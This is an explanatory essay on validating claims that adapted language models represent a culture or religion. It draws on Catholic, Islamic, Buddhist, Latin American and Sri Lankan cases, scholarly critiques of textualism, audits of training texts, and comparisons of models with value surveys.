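# Validating claims that a fine-tuned model represents a culture or value tradition

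## What is claimed when a model is said to represent a culture

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it in English, and its answers tend to lean toward the values of English-speaking societies. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a review of 127 publications by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, cites several studies in which models were closer to the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations than to those of other people. Companies, governments and university groups have responded by adapting models to one nation or one religion, and many of them claim that the adapted model represents the people of that nation or religion. Validating such a claim is harder than checking a model's arithmetic, partly because there is no answer key for most of a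 culture's beliefs and values, and partly because "represents" covers several different claims that call for different evidence.

HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, makes one of the broadest of these claims. In August 2025 it launched a chat app built on its own Arabic model, ALLAM 34B, which it described in the announcement as "Fluent in Islamic Culture, Values and Heritage" (HUMAIN, 2025). The intended audience was more than 400 million Arabic speakers and 2 billion Muslims. HUMAIN reports that over 600 domain experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model, which is a serious effort. But the only test it cites is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and a good score on it is weak evidence that a Muslim in Jakarta or Dakar would recognise the model's values as their own.

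The claims about LatamGPT concern a region. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence led the project. At the launch in February 2026, President Gabriel Boric said "we're defending our identity and our right to exist", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities*. The developers use more sober language in their model card (copy hosted by the user StudioRose95), describing a focus on "representing the region's linguistic, cultural, and regional particularities" across 20 countries.

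LatamGPT's developers released the model in June 2026 without benchmark figures, so the language-model researcher vgaraujov tested it and reported the results in *Local Knowledge at a Price*. On about 105,000 questions about Latin American food, wildlife, geography, traditions and public figures, LatamGPT gave an acceptable answer 39.5% of the time, against 37.6% for the general model its developers had started from. On a Spanish test of academic reasoning, its score fell from 61.5 to 45.8. These results are some evidence of a small gain in local knowledge, but the tests do not measure whether the model shares anybody's values.

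Magisterium AI is a question-answering service on Catholic teaching from the company Longbeard. ("Magisterium" is the Latin term for the Church's teaching authority and for what it teaches.) Its founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What is Catholic AI?* that his team designs every part of the system so that it "properly represents what the church believes". This claim is narrower than the other two and easier to test, though it is hard to specify what "the church" refers to.

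### How developers adapt a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of data. The LatamGPT team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a model from the American company Meta, in two stages. They first continued its original kind of training, predicting the next piece of text, on about 297 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of regional material, and then trained it on examples of instructions and good replies. Whatever the model learned from Meta's training remains unless the new data changes it.

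An adapter has a similar effect but takes fewer resources to train. The developer freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights for one purpose, such as one culture. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a large table of weights W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a width of 8 hold about 65,500 between them, or 0.4% as many. Developers can then use one base model with a different adapter for each group. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) used both full fine-tuning and LoRA to train open models on what they call Sri Lankan societal values.

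In prompting, a user or developer instructs the model in words, for example to answer as a devout Catholic or as a farmer in Peru, without changing its weights. TrueCatholic AI uses this method, with a written charter of Catholic principles that can be given to any general model as instructions. Its *Unapologetically Catholic* describes the charter as still under pastoral review.

People often confuse these methods. ThePrint, an Indian news site, described Magisterium AI as having been "trained on" more than 32,000 Catholic teachings. Sanders, however, says the system searches a database of Church documents and passes the relevant text to a general model, with instructions on how to use it. He tried fine-tuning but gave it up because he found the results unreliable on unusual questions. His company now wants to train a Catholic model, Ephrem, from scratch. A faithful answer from Magisterium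 AI is therefore a result of the search, the instructions and the general model, and is not evidence that fine-tuning can instil a faith.

### Four meanings of "represents"

If a married couple ask a Catholic model whether they may use the contraceptive pill, at least four answers are defensible, depending on what the model's makers have promised.

One possible claim is that a model reproduces a group's spread of opinions. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be 'More Inclusive'* (2025) reports that in a February 2025 survey of 1,787 US Catholics, 84% said the Church should allow Catholics to use birth control. A model that represents US Catholics in this sense, asked the same question as a hundred randomly chosen members of the group, should say yes about 84 times. If it said yes every time, it would match the majority but leave out the dissenters. The stricter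 goal, which researchers call distributional match, is for the whole spread of the model's answers to agree with the group's. The benchmark is a good survey, and scoring a model against one is a separate technical subject.

Pew asked what the Church *should* allow. A Catholic can say that it should allow the pill while knowing that it does not, so the 84% figure does not measure what Catholics think the Church teaches or what they do themselves.

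**Stating the authoritative teaching.** Here the correct answer to the couple is no, all hundred times. The best-known modern statement of the teaching is *Humanae Vitae*, which Pope Paul VI issued in 1968. Pope Leo XIV reaffirmed the teaching at a general audience in October 2026, as reported in Catholic Culture's *Pope, in audience on Vatican II, upholds Council's teaching on contraception*. A good answer would add that, as Pew explains, the Church does not object when married couples space births by abstaining during fertile periods, but does object to methods that stop sex from resulting in conception, including condoms, the pill and sterilisation. Even if every Catholic disagreed with the teaching, this answer would report it correctly until someone with the authority to change it did so.

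The standard of truth is therefore a set of texts plus the people entitled to interpret them. The Church's texts can leave a question open even if they are, as Sanders (2025) told a London audience, "Radically Consistent" and free of contradiction. *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, a Religion News Service column, describes asking Magisterium AI three times about women deacons. It replied that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be ordained as deacons. According to the column, a Church synod has left the matter under discussion, and the system had relied on two articles from a conservative journal as though they were official. If so, the system's error was to present an unsettled question as settled teaching. A faithful report of a tradition must also distinguish doctrine from rules the Church could relax, such as priestly celibacy, and from questions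 that remain unsettled.

**Reasoning as a competent adherent would.** Most couples who ask about contraception have a particular situation in mind. They may already have four children, a doctor may have warned against another pregnancy, or the wife may take the pill for a medical condition and wonder whether that counts as contraception. A competent Catholic would separate the aim of spacing births from the means of doing it, ask what the drug is for, and know when to send the couple to a priest. Longbeard's team expected straightforward questions about doctrine but soon found that users described their own lives and asked what the Church would say to them. Sanders says the system answered such questions poorly until the team added papal homilies and audiences, in which popes had applied general principles to everyday situations.

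There is no single correct answer to check against, since two well-formed Catholics may advise the same couple differently and both reason soundly. People trained in the tradition have to judge whether the argument raises the right considerations, gives them recognisable weight and goes no further than the tradition does. Sounding right is poor evidence. In *scholastic-llm SFT-v2*, pleyva2004 fine-tuned a small model to write in a historical scholastic style, and warns users that it is not a theological authority.

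Saying that a model represents a culture can mean that members accept it as speaking for them. Accuracy alone does not secure that acceptance. In an article that Asia Times republished, Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan describe "Father Justin", a chatbot dressed as a priest, which the lobby group Catholic Answers launched in 2024. It offered absolution, and reportedly told someone that a baby could be baptised with Gatorade. After complaints, Catholic Answers demoted it to a lay theologian. The trouble was partly bad doctrine and partly the act of presenting a program as clergy at all. In a starker case, Sikhism's governing body has banned AI depictions of the Sikh gurus and scriptures altogether. The makers of KhalsaGPT, a chatbot on Sikhism, have stopped active work on it, citing the risk of wrong answers on sacred matters and their respect for that body.

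On contraception, whether Catholics accept a model as representing them depends on which Catholics are asked. A model that accurately recites the official position might satisfy a bishop, but many of the 84% could fairly say it does not represent them. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* quotes Sanders as saying "The AI is not the Magisterium", and notes that the Vatican has not formally approved the tool. Only members can provide evidence of acceptance, and they can later withdraw their consent.

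### When the standards conflict

A model that always gives the couple the official answer states Church doctrine perfectly. If we count the same "no" as its reply to Pew's question, the model represents US Catholics badly, missing the survey figure by 84 percentage points. Both scores are correct because they measure different things. A well-made system could do well on both by telling the user what the Church teaches and then what Catholics think of it, but only if its makers recognize that these are separate questions. Liu and colleagues observe that research on language models often overlooks the distinction between descriptive morality (what a group's members actually hold) and normative morality (what they ought to hold).

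National projects face an extra difficulty because most nations have no single authority that defines their values. Muthugala and colleagues note that Sri Lanka lacks an official framework of values, so they derived one from a survey. They questioned 205 people online, kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed, and used a commercial model to turn Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 training examples, each presenting a situation as supporting one of those values. The training data therefore treats a value with 55% support and one with 95% support alike as Sri Lankan values, and leaves out the views of those who disagreed. With 205 respondents, the margin of error for a value with about half support is also roughly five points either way at the team's chosen 85% confidence level, and that assumes a random sample. A value endorsed by 52% of respondents might well be a minority view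 in the population. The team acknowledges part of this, warning that the list is not "a complete catalog of all Sri Lankan values", but the paper's title refers to alignment with "Sri Lankan Societal Values" without that qualification.

### Naming the group, place, period and questions

A claim that a model represents a culture becomes testable once it specifies whose views the model represents, where, when and on which questions. Whether the claim is true can depend on any one of these details.

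Whether a model represents a culture depends on which group is meant. Among US Catholics, 84% want the Church to allow birth control, but the figure is 72% among the roughly three in ten who attend Mass weekly and 90% among the rest. A model trained on the writing of weekly attenders that matched their views exactly would therefore be 12 points off for US Catholics as a whole. On women priests, the majority view reverses, with 59% of all US Catholics in favour but only 41% of weekly attenders.

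Place matters for the same reason. The Washington Times (2024) reported on an earlier Pew survey in which most Catholics in the United States and six Latin American countries wanted birth control allowed. Those seven countries are a fair basis for a claim about Catholics in the Americas, but not about Catholics in Nigeria or the Philippines. Describing a model as representing "Catholic opinion" without naming a place implies that it represents them too.

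Opinions also change, sometimes quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of US Catholics in favour of women priests fell from 64% to 59%, a statistically significant drop, while opinion on birth control barely changed. Official answers go out of date too. The columnist who tested Magisterium AI complained that it had missed the May 2024 ordination of a deaconess in the Greek Orthodox Church in Zimbabwe.

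Makers most often leave out the range of questions their claim covers. Liu and colleagues point out that the people who build these systems have no agreed definition of "culture," and they offer a classification that ranges from cuisine and dialect to moral norms and how relatives address each other. A model can improve on some of these without improving on others. LatamGPT's two-point gain in local knowledge supports a claim about its knowledge of dishes and public figures, but a claim about how Latin Americans see family duty would need its own test.

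### Terms for judging a test

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results when someone repeats it or makes trivial changes to its wording. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

In the Sri Lankan project, three annotators independently decided which of the 40 values applied to each of 100 news items. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.81. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so their agreement was 81% of the way from chance to unanimity. This is good reliability. It shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not whether Sri Lankans live by those values. To check validity, the team asked five Sri Lankans from different backgrounds whether the material was representative, and all five said it was. This is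 face validity, the weakest kind, which means that the material looks right to those who inspect it. Even if the five had been chosen at random, all of them would approve about one time in twenty in a population where only 55% approved.

A model can also fail by stereotyping or caricaturing a group. A stereotype is a generalisation about a group that someone applies to its members regardless of how they differ. A model applies one if it assumes that any Catholic user wants birth control forbidden, which would be wrong for most US Catholics. A caricature makes a group recognisable by exaggerating what sets it apart, as when a simulated Catholic mentions the rosary even when discussing the weather. LatamGPT's developers wanted to avoid this kind of failure. According to Buenos Aires Times' *Latam-GPT* (2026), they hoped to counter "prejudices" and to stop depictions of Latin America from always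 "looking the same".

Researchers often compare a model's answers with human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of values and beliefs that social scientists have run in waves since 1981. Interviewers put a largely common questionnaire to national samples of adults, on subjects such as family, religion, work, politics and trust in other people. One well-known set of questions asks how justifiable various acts are, on a scale from 1 to 10. The survey is useful for this comparison because it provides the full distribution of answers to the same questions in dozens of countries, and researchers can put those questions to a model. But its designers built it to compare countries, so a researcher studying Catholics or Muslims has to pick them out by the religion they report, from samples that weren't drawn for that purpose. The questionnaire also covers a limited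 set of topics. In the 2017 to 2022 wave, for example, the common list of acts to be judged included divorce and abortion but not contraception.

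## Why a group's texts can misrepresent the group

Language models learn from text, so developers who want a model to represent a religion or a nation usually start by collecting its writings. But those writings can differ from what the group's members believe and do. For example, a model trained only on papal documents would be unlikely to predict that 84% of US Catholics want the Church to allow birth control. Using such a model as a guide to ordinary Catholics would be a case of textualism, which means treating a tradition's authoritative writings as sufficient evidence of what its followers believe and do. Scholars of religion were debating textualism decades before developers could fine-tune chatbots. Most of their examples are Buddhist, but their arguments apply to training data with little change.

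### Monks, money and inscriptions

The historian Gregory Schopen made the best-known case against textualism in *Archaeology and Protestant presuppositions in the study of Indian Buddhism* (1991). He starts with the two kinds of evidence that ancient Indian Buddhists left. The first is scriptures and monastic rules, which survive mainly in manuscripts from many centuries later. The second is ruins, burials and inscriptions, including short records of who paid for a pillar or a statue. Modern scholars had both but gave priority to the texts, using archaeology mostly to illustrate what they already believed from their reading.

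Buddhist monks composed the scriptures to teach an ideal, and Schopen calls the resulting picture of monastic life a set of "carefully contrived ideal paradigms". A donor's inscription is a by-product of something a Buddhist did, and it has a location and often an approximate date. If the two conflict over what Buddhists did, the inscription should normally take precedence.

Buddhist monastic rules allowed a monk to own only a few things and barred him from handling money. Yet monks and nuns appear among the donors in inscriptions from early Buddhist sites all over India, which means many of them must have had property to give away. Schopen cites the 19th-century scholar Georg Bühler, who noticed these donors at Sanchi, a Buddhist monument in central India. Bühler reasoned that since Buddhist ascetics could not own anything, they must have begged for the money. He assumed that they followed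 the rule, and so explained away the evidence that they did not.

Burials are another example. At excavated sites, smaller stupas usually crowd around a large central stupa (a domed monument), which Buddhists believed held a relic of the Buddha. Most of the smaller ones contain the remains of local monks, who seem to have wanted to lie close to the relic themselves, much as many Christians have wanted to lie near a saint. Yet many scholars had described the worship of relics as a concession by learned monks to uneducated laypeople.

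To explain the error, Schopen points to the Protestant reformers of the sixteenth century, who located true religion in scripture and belief and regarded relics and images as corruptions of it. He suggests that European scholars absorbed this idea at home and applied it in India without noticing. This is the most speculative part of his argument, but the rest does not depend on it, because Bühler's inference would be just as bad whatever religious assumptions led him to it.

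A text can also predate by centuries any other evidence that people did what it recommends. Schopen's *The Mahayana and the Middle Period in Indian Buddhism* discusses the Perfection of Wisdom in Eight Thousand Lines, a scripture that dates from perhaps the beginning of the Common Era and recommends copying and worshipping the book itself. Apart from other texts, the evidence that Indians did so comes almost a thousand years later. In the eleventh century, a laywoman at Sarnath had the book copied and paid for its recitation for as long as the moon, the sun and the earth should last. Worshippers put so much ointment and scented powder on manuscripts of the period that the covers are still stained. Before then, even Buddhist philosophers seldom cited the scripture. Candrakīrti's best-known commentary cites it four times and a rival scripture more than twenty times.

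In China, by contrast, the same literature was already very important to the educated upper classes by the third and fourth centuries. A model trained on the scripture could therefore describe a real religious practice but be wrong about India in the year 300.

### Religion outside the texts

While Schopen looked for evidence of practice in stones, other scholars have looked for it among living people, an approach they call the study of lived religion. Robert Orsi's *The Madonna of 115th Street* is a history of Italian Catholics in Harlem from 1880 to 1950, centred on their annual street festival for the Virgin Mary. Orsi used written sources but also spent time listening to people, and he learned as much from how they treated him as from what they told him. The sociologist Meredith McGuire, in *Lived Religion* (2008), contrasts religion as people practise it every day with religion as authorities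 prescribe it. Nancy Ammerman collected people's stories and photographs of their daily lives, and looked for religion in homes and offices as well as in congregations.

Vasudha Narayanan, a scholar of Hinduism, describes how her family took care to choose the right lentils for particular holidays. Academics wrote far more about Hindu philosophies of liberation than about practices like this. A model trained on the Sanskrit classics would have the same imbalance, and might well explain the liberation of the soul fluently but give no useful answer about what to cook for a holiday.

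Some scholars argue that Europeans constructed textual versions of Asian religions and then judged Asians by them. In *The British Discovery of Buddhism* (1988), Philip Almond argued that Victorian writers came to treat manuscripts that Europeans owned, edited and translated as the real Buddhism, and could then describe the Buddhists of their own day as having declined from it. In *Orientalism and Religion* (1999), Richard King similarly argued that colonial-era scholars of India relied on Sanskrit texts and the learned brahmins who interpreted them, and treated one strand of philosophy as the core of Hinduism. A developer would repeat the Victorian mistake by treating a fine-tuned model's answer as the religion and a believer's different answer as an error.

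### In defence of texts

Many believers themselves treat texts as the authority on what they ought to do. Muslim jurists derive rulings from the Quran and the Hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), and ordinary Muslims ask for those rulings because they intend to follow them. In Theravāda Buddhism, the main tradition of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, monastic lawyers worked out methods for interpreting the rules more loosely, which they would not have bothered to do if they had considered the rules irrelevant. A monk who has money despite a rule against it is in a different position from one who has no such rule, and a model that reflected only the fact that monks have money would miss this difference.

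Texts are also part of practice, since people recite them, pay for copies of them and, as at Sarnath, worship them. A careful reader can also find evidence of conduct in them. Schopen (1994) argued from two monastic codes in *The Monastic Ownership of Servants or Slaves*, which examines another awkward kind of monastic property. Some codes regulate lending at interest and the debts of dead monks, and such rules would be odd if monks never had money. In *On some who are not allowed to become Buddhist Monks or nuns*, Schopen adds that the Pali code, which Western scholars have usually cited, may be the least representative, so part of the problem may have been that scholars generalised from the wrong text.

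Inscriptions have their own biases. Poor Buddhists could not afford to donate a pillar, so they are mostly missing from donors' inscriptions. Some donors bear titles such as "knower of the Dhamma" (the Buddha's teaching), which historians have taken as proof of high monastic rank, but a stonecutter can copy a polite formula as easily as a scribe can. Monks who kept the rule against owning property had nothing to donate, so the inscriptions are bound to overrepresent monks who broke it. This is a serious problem for Schopen's strongest claim, that there is "no actual evidence" that Buddhists put the textual ideal even partly into practice, because obeying a rule against owning things would leave few archaeological traces.

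The diagnosis of Protestant bias is weaker still. Medieval Catholic scholars spent centuries writing commentaries on texts, as did Hindu and Buddhist philosophers who had no contact with Protestants. Charles Hallisey, in *Roads Taken and Not Taken in the Study of Theravāda Buddhism* (1995), pointed out that European scholars learned from Asian monks and that some of their preferences echoed those of their teachers. A Sri Lankan monk might be as convinced as a Victorian scholar that true Buddhism was in the Pali canon. But the two sides did not meet as equals, and *Dynamics and Stability in the Encounters between Asian Buddhists and European Christians* cautions that European intrusion limited Buddhists' agency. *"Hinduism" and the History of "Religion"* argues that scholars who deny that Hinduism is a religion are themselves relying on a Christian idea of religion.

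The critics may have exaggerated their predecessors' faults, too. In *Buddhist Studies as a Discipline and the Role of Theory* (1995), José Ignacio Cabezón notes that Eugène Burnouf, arguably the founder of the field, was already using inscriptions to interpret texts. Cabezón allows that the critics may be attacking a caricature of traditional scholarship, though he thinks it is up to the traditionalists to show this. Luis O. Gómez, another scholar of Buddhism, also thinks the complaint is partly a caricature.

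A text is evidence of what its authors wanted people to believe or do, but it takes further evidence to find out how many people did. Training a model on a group's canon therefore doesn't show that the model represents the believers. This doesn't justify discarding the canon or assuming that the evidence used in its place will be neutral.

### Models that claim only to state doctrine

If a developer promises only an accurate account of doctrine, most of this criticism does not apply. The right source for the monastic rule on money is the rule itself, and the donors at Sanchi are irrelevant to that question. But the developer still has to decide which texts count, and many religions contain several schools that read the same scriptures differently.

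Sunni jurists disagree about whether Muslims may eat mussels. Jurists of the Hanafi school, which predominates in Pakistan, generally say no, while those of the Shafi'i school, which predominates in Indonesia, say yes. Both schools are centuries old. A chatbot that replies "Islam permits shellfish" is giving good advice in Jakarta but bad advice in Lahore, and quoting the Quran more accurately would not fix this.

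*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) argues that chatbots generally risk making unresolved disputes look like consensus, because developers tend to optimise them to produce one fluent answer. Islamic scholars regard disagreement between jurists as normal and often productive. Jurists also distinguish definitive evidence from presumptive evidence, and sound hadith from weak ones, but a chatbot can present an invented quotation, a weak hadith and a respectable minority opinion in the same confident tone. Ahmad surveys the available systems but does not measure how often these problems occur, so his findings are risks to test for. He recommends that a chatbot name the school behind each ruling and mention other authoritative opinions where they exist.

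An accuracy score also depends on which school's standards are used. The Gospel Coalition, a network of evangelical churches in the Reformed tradition, compared seven general AI platforms, rather than models fine-tuned on Christian writing, on "theological accuracy". According to Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions*, DeepSeek came first by a wide margin. A Catholic or Orthodox panel might have ranked the platforms differently, so a high score should be reported with the name of the tradition that judged it.

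Translation creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the King James Version, Isaiah prophesies that "a virgin shall conceive", while the New Revised Standard Version has "young woman". Christians have argued over this verse for centuries because Matthew's gospel applies it to the birth of Jesus. A model fine-tuned on one translation would learn one side of the argument as though it were what the Bible says. Ahmad asks developers of Islamic systems to track which translation and commentary an answer is based on, and Bible developers could usefully do the same.

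### An audit of training texts

Before testing a model's answers, a developer can ask some simple questions about the writing that went into it. The obvious one is who the authors were. Suppose subgroup i makes up a share pᵢ of a religion's members and each of its members writes wᵢ pages. Its share of the collected text is then

cᵢ = pᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ

If a church has 5 priests and 95 laypeople, and each priest writes 50 pages for every page a layperson writes, the priests write 250 of every 345 pages, or about 72% of the text. A model trained on that text will mostly learn how priests write. The same arithmetic applies between denominations. Christianity Today warned in 2023 that in a Bible chatbot's database, "prolific Presbyterians will win over the quiet Quakers".

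A developer who knows who wrote what can correct for this by weighting each subgroup's text by pᵢ/cᵢ. In the imaginary church, a lay page would count about fifty times as much as a clerical one. Even then, the laypeople who write may differ from those who don't. The correction also fails for people who left no writing, because they have no text to weight. In many traditions, this group includes most women and most poor people for most of history. Developers can either gather new evidence about them, such as interviews and recordings, or narrow the claim to the people who wrote.

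The intended readers also matter. A catechism for children, a manual for confessors and a polemic against a rival sect may all express the same doctrine, but they differ in what they leave out and how certain they sound. This is probably why adding papal homilies, which address ordinary Catholics, improved Magisterium AI's answers to personal questions. Authors who write to persuade can also mislead readers about how many people agree with them. The Ratnāvalī, which scholars generally attribute to the philosopher Nāgārjuna, praises Buddhism's Mahāyāna movement extravagantly. But Schopen concludes that the movement was still struggling for acceptance, because the author often complains that people ridicule it.

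For each text, the audit should record when somebody wrote it, when members of the group actually used it, and which translation the developer chose. The date of composition alone is not enough, as the thousand-year delay for the Perfection of Wisdom shows. Monastic codes can mislead in the same way. Some contain elaborate rules for steam rooms, but the earliest Buddhist monastic sites in India are caves and rubble shelters, whose inhabitants would have had no use for such rules.

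A group's texts also contain both rules and descriptions of behavior, and the grammar often doesn't distinguish them. "A monk does not handle money" could be either. A model learns to predict the sentence in both cases during fine-tuning, and unless the surrounding text makes the difference clear, it may later state the rule as a fact about monks. Developers could label the two kinds of passage. After training, they could also run a simple check by asking the model both what members of the group should do and what most of them do. If it gives the same answer to both across dozens of questions on which surveys show a gap, it has probably learned only the ideal.

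Finally, the audit should separate writing by the group from writing about it. Missionaries, colonial officials and journalists have written a great deal about other people's religions, and a model trained on this text may learn to portray a group as outsiders do. Researchers have measured this out-group imitation in language models. The two kinds of writing are sometimes hard to separate. In the Sri Lankan project, a commercial model generated the training examples from local news, so some of what the new model learned about Sri Lankan values may reflect how the commercial model portrays them.

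An audit of the fine-tuning texts cannot establish that a model is unfaithful, because the base model was trained on far more text and might supply what they lack. But an audit does identify which claims the texts could support and which would need evidence from people. Outsiders can only audit the texts if the developer discloses the sources, and many developers do not. Among the Islamic chatbots in Ahmad's comparison, HadithGPT's developers disclose training on about 40,000 hadith, SheikhGPT's disclose very little, and IslamicGPT's disclose nothing. Christian products are not obviously better. Lausanne Global Analysis, an evangelical publication, notes that developers market their chatbots as "more Christian" than ChatGPT, and that such claims are hard to verify quantitatively.

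### The Bible Society's study of chatbots

In January 2026, a pilot study by Bible Society, a British charity that promotes the Bible, examined whether Bible apps favour some theological traditions over others (Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues, *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias*). The researchers worked with the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology. The Centre's *AI, Bible Apps and Hermeneutics* explains that they deliberately chose questions on which Christians may disagree.

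Three of the six questions concerned biblical theology, such as what the Bible teaches about equality between men and women, and the other three asked for an explanation of particular passages. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* lists the systems as ChatGPT, Bible GPT, Cross Talk, Biblia Chat and Bible Chat. Kurlberg and colleagues say they studied four Bible apps, so ChatGPT was presumably included as a general model for comparison. The researchers graded the answers on criteria that included attention to the author's intent, application to life, and the use of one part of scripture to interpret another.

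They also disguised their location so that the chatbots would treat them as users in other countries. *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (Creighton, 2026) says this was to avoid a Western bias, whereas *Chatbots have 'evangelical' bias, says Bible Society* (Rees Green) says it was to see whether the theology changed with the user's apparent location. The second would be the more interesting experiment. One question asked what Exodus 3–4, in which God sends Moses to free the Israelites from slavery, means "in my context", and Christians in São Paulo and Surrey might reasonably expect different answers.

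The report's main finding was "a clear leaning towards evangelical theologies". The chatbots tended to be conservative on sexuality. They often presented one reading of a passage as definitive and seldom mentioned historical, sacramental or tradition-based readings. The researchers found much of the writing clear and compassionate, though. They were also struck by how pious ChatGPT sounded, with some answers opening "Ah, the Bible!"

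The audit suggests that BibleGPT's evangelical lean may come from its training material, which, according to Rees Green, was non-denominational evangelical Bible studies. These are prescriptive texts, written by members of one wing of Protestantism for readers who mostly share their assumptions. Such a collection contains little about how Orthodox Christians read scripture, or how Catholics do, though Catholics make up about half of the world's Christians.

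But the study cannot show that the training texts caused the lean. As with Magisterium AI, "trained on" may be used loosely and need not mean fine-tuning. The base models may also lean evangelical already, since American evangelicals have put a great deal of writing online. Rees Green describes Bible Chat as trained "in the Romanian tradition". Most Romanians are Orthodox, so if that means Orthodox texts, an evangelical lean in Bible Chat would have to come from somewhere else. To settle this, researchers would need to put the same questions to one base model before any adaptation, after fine-tuning on evangelical texts, and after fine-tuning on Orthodox ones.

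The sample is also very small. If the researchers asked each question once, five chatbots and six questions make thirty answers for each location, and chatbots often answer the same question differently on another day. The result is a credible sign of a problem and fits what is known about BibleGPT's sources, but it would be unwise to use it to rank the apps.

Whether an evangelical lean is a fault depends on what the developer has promised. In an app for evangelicals, it would be a sign of success. It becomes a misrepresentation when an app presents the evangelical reading as simply what the Bible means, and its users, some of them Catholic, may not know that their own church reads the passage differently. This could affect many people, since a Bible Society director put Bible Chat's users at 25 million. The study does not show whether the chatbots' answers match what Christians believe,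 because theologians compared the answers with traditions of interpretation, not with a survey of churchgoers.

Bible Society is developing an AI Bible tool, with a pilot for Chinese speakers, and the audit would be a good place to start. The most obvious text to use is the Chinese Union Version, which Western Protestant missionaries translated and which has had unparalleled status among Chinese Christians for about a century. Chao-Chun Liu's *Discipled by the West?* examines how the missionaries' theology may have shaped the translation and, through it, Chinese Christianity. But an auditor who rejected this Bible because outsiders translated it would be discarding the one that millions of Chinese Christians regard as their own.

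## Comparing a model's answers with value surveys

Surveys can reach people who have never written anything, and researchers can score a model by how far its answers are from the respondents' answers. This gives a convenient single number, but that number depends on choices the researcher makes, and a model can score well for reasons that have little to do with the culture.

### From a questionnaire to a score

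A researcher first chooses a population and a set of questions. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the 2017 to 2022 wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), which covered over 80,000 people in 66 countries. They kept the 65 countries with more than 1,000 respondents and left out the demographic questions.

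Some survey questions make no sense to ask a model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) changed "your life" to "human life" and dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, which left 143 questions. The study prompted models without fine-tuning them. The edits are sensible, but they mean the people and the models answered slightly different questions. For example, someone can think religion matters a great deal in human life but hardly at all in their own.

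The researcher then decides whom the model should answer for. Cao and colleagues' prompts begin "How would someone from Andorra answer the following question", followed by a question such as how interested the person is in politics, and four lettered options. This tests whether the model can predict Andorrans' answers (about 15% said "very interested" and 28% "not at all"). Libovický named no country, which tests the values the model expresses by default. A model could predict Andorrans' answers well without expressing their values by default, so a developer who claims that a model holds a culture's values should test it without naming the culture in the prompt.

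Next, the researcher has to turn the model's output into answers. Before a model writes anything, it computes a score z for each possible next piece of text. Cao and colleagues take the scores of the option letters and convert them to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If options A to D score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. The researcher treats these as the predicted shares of the population who would choose each option.

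Researchers who cannot see the scores can ask the same question many times and count the replies. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, prompted ten commercial models 20 times per question and took each model's most common answer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of the time, and the team excluded eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions. Excluding controversial questions is hard to avoid, but groups often differ most on them.

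A less direct method is to ask a model to imagine surveying ten random people and report what they say. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, did this with general models and used another model to label each imagined reply as for or against. They then checked whether the topics with the most support in the replies also had the most support in the real survey. This rank correlation only compares the order of the topics, so a model that overestimated support for every topic by 20 percentage points would still get a perfect score.

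### The Inglehart-Welzel map

The best-known summary of the WVS is a chart by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel that shows each country as a point. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. It measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). People in countries near the bottom also tend to stress deference to authority and to reject divorce and abortion. The horizontal axis runs from survival values to self-expression values, with Sweden far to the right. Survival values put economic and physical security first, and self-expression values emphasise individual freedom and tolerance.

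Inglehart and Welzel derived the axes by factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain why answers to different questions are correlated. They report that the two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators. This figure excludes variation between people in the same country.

A researcher can place a model on the map by asking it the same questions and treating its average answers as a country's. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) did this with current models in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human, it landed among the countries of Catholic Europe. When they told it to answer as an average person from a particular country, it moved towards that country's position but did not reach it.

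The map is easy to read, and a large error on it is informative, but a small error is less so because two populations can land on the same point with different answers to the underlying questions. A devout community might also reasonably object that the map isn't neutral, since the World Values Survey describes movement towards the upper right as part of an "emancipatory moral progression" and so treats leaving that community's values behind as progress.

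### Averages and distributions

Any score based on averages can miss a complete mismatch between a model's answers and a group's. Suppose people in a group rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, and half answer 1 and half answer 10. A model answers 5 half the time and 6 half the time. Both averages are 5.5, so the model's measured error is zero, even though it never gave an answer that anyone in the group gave.

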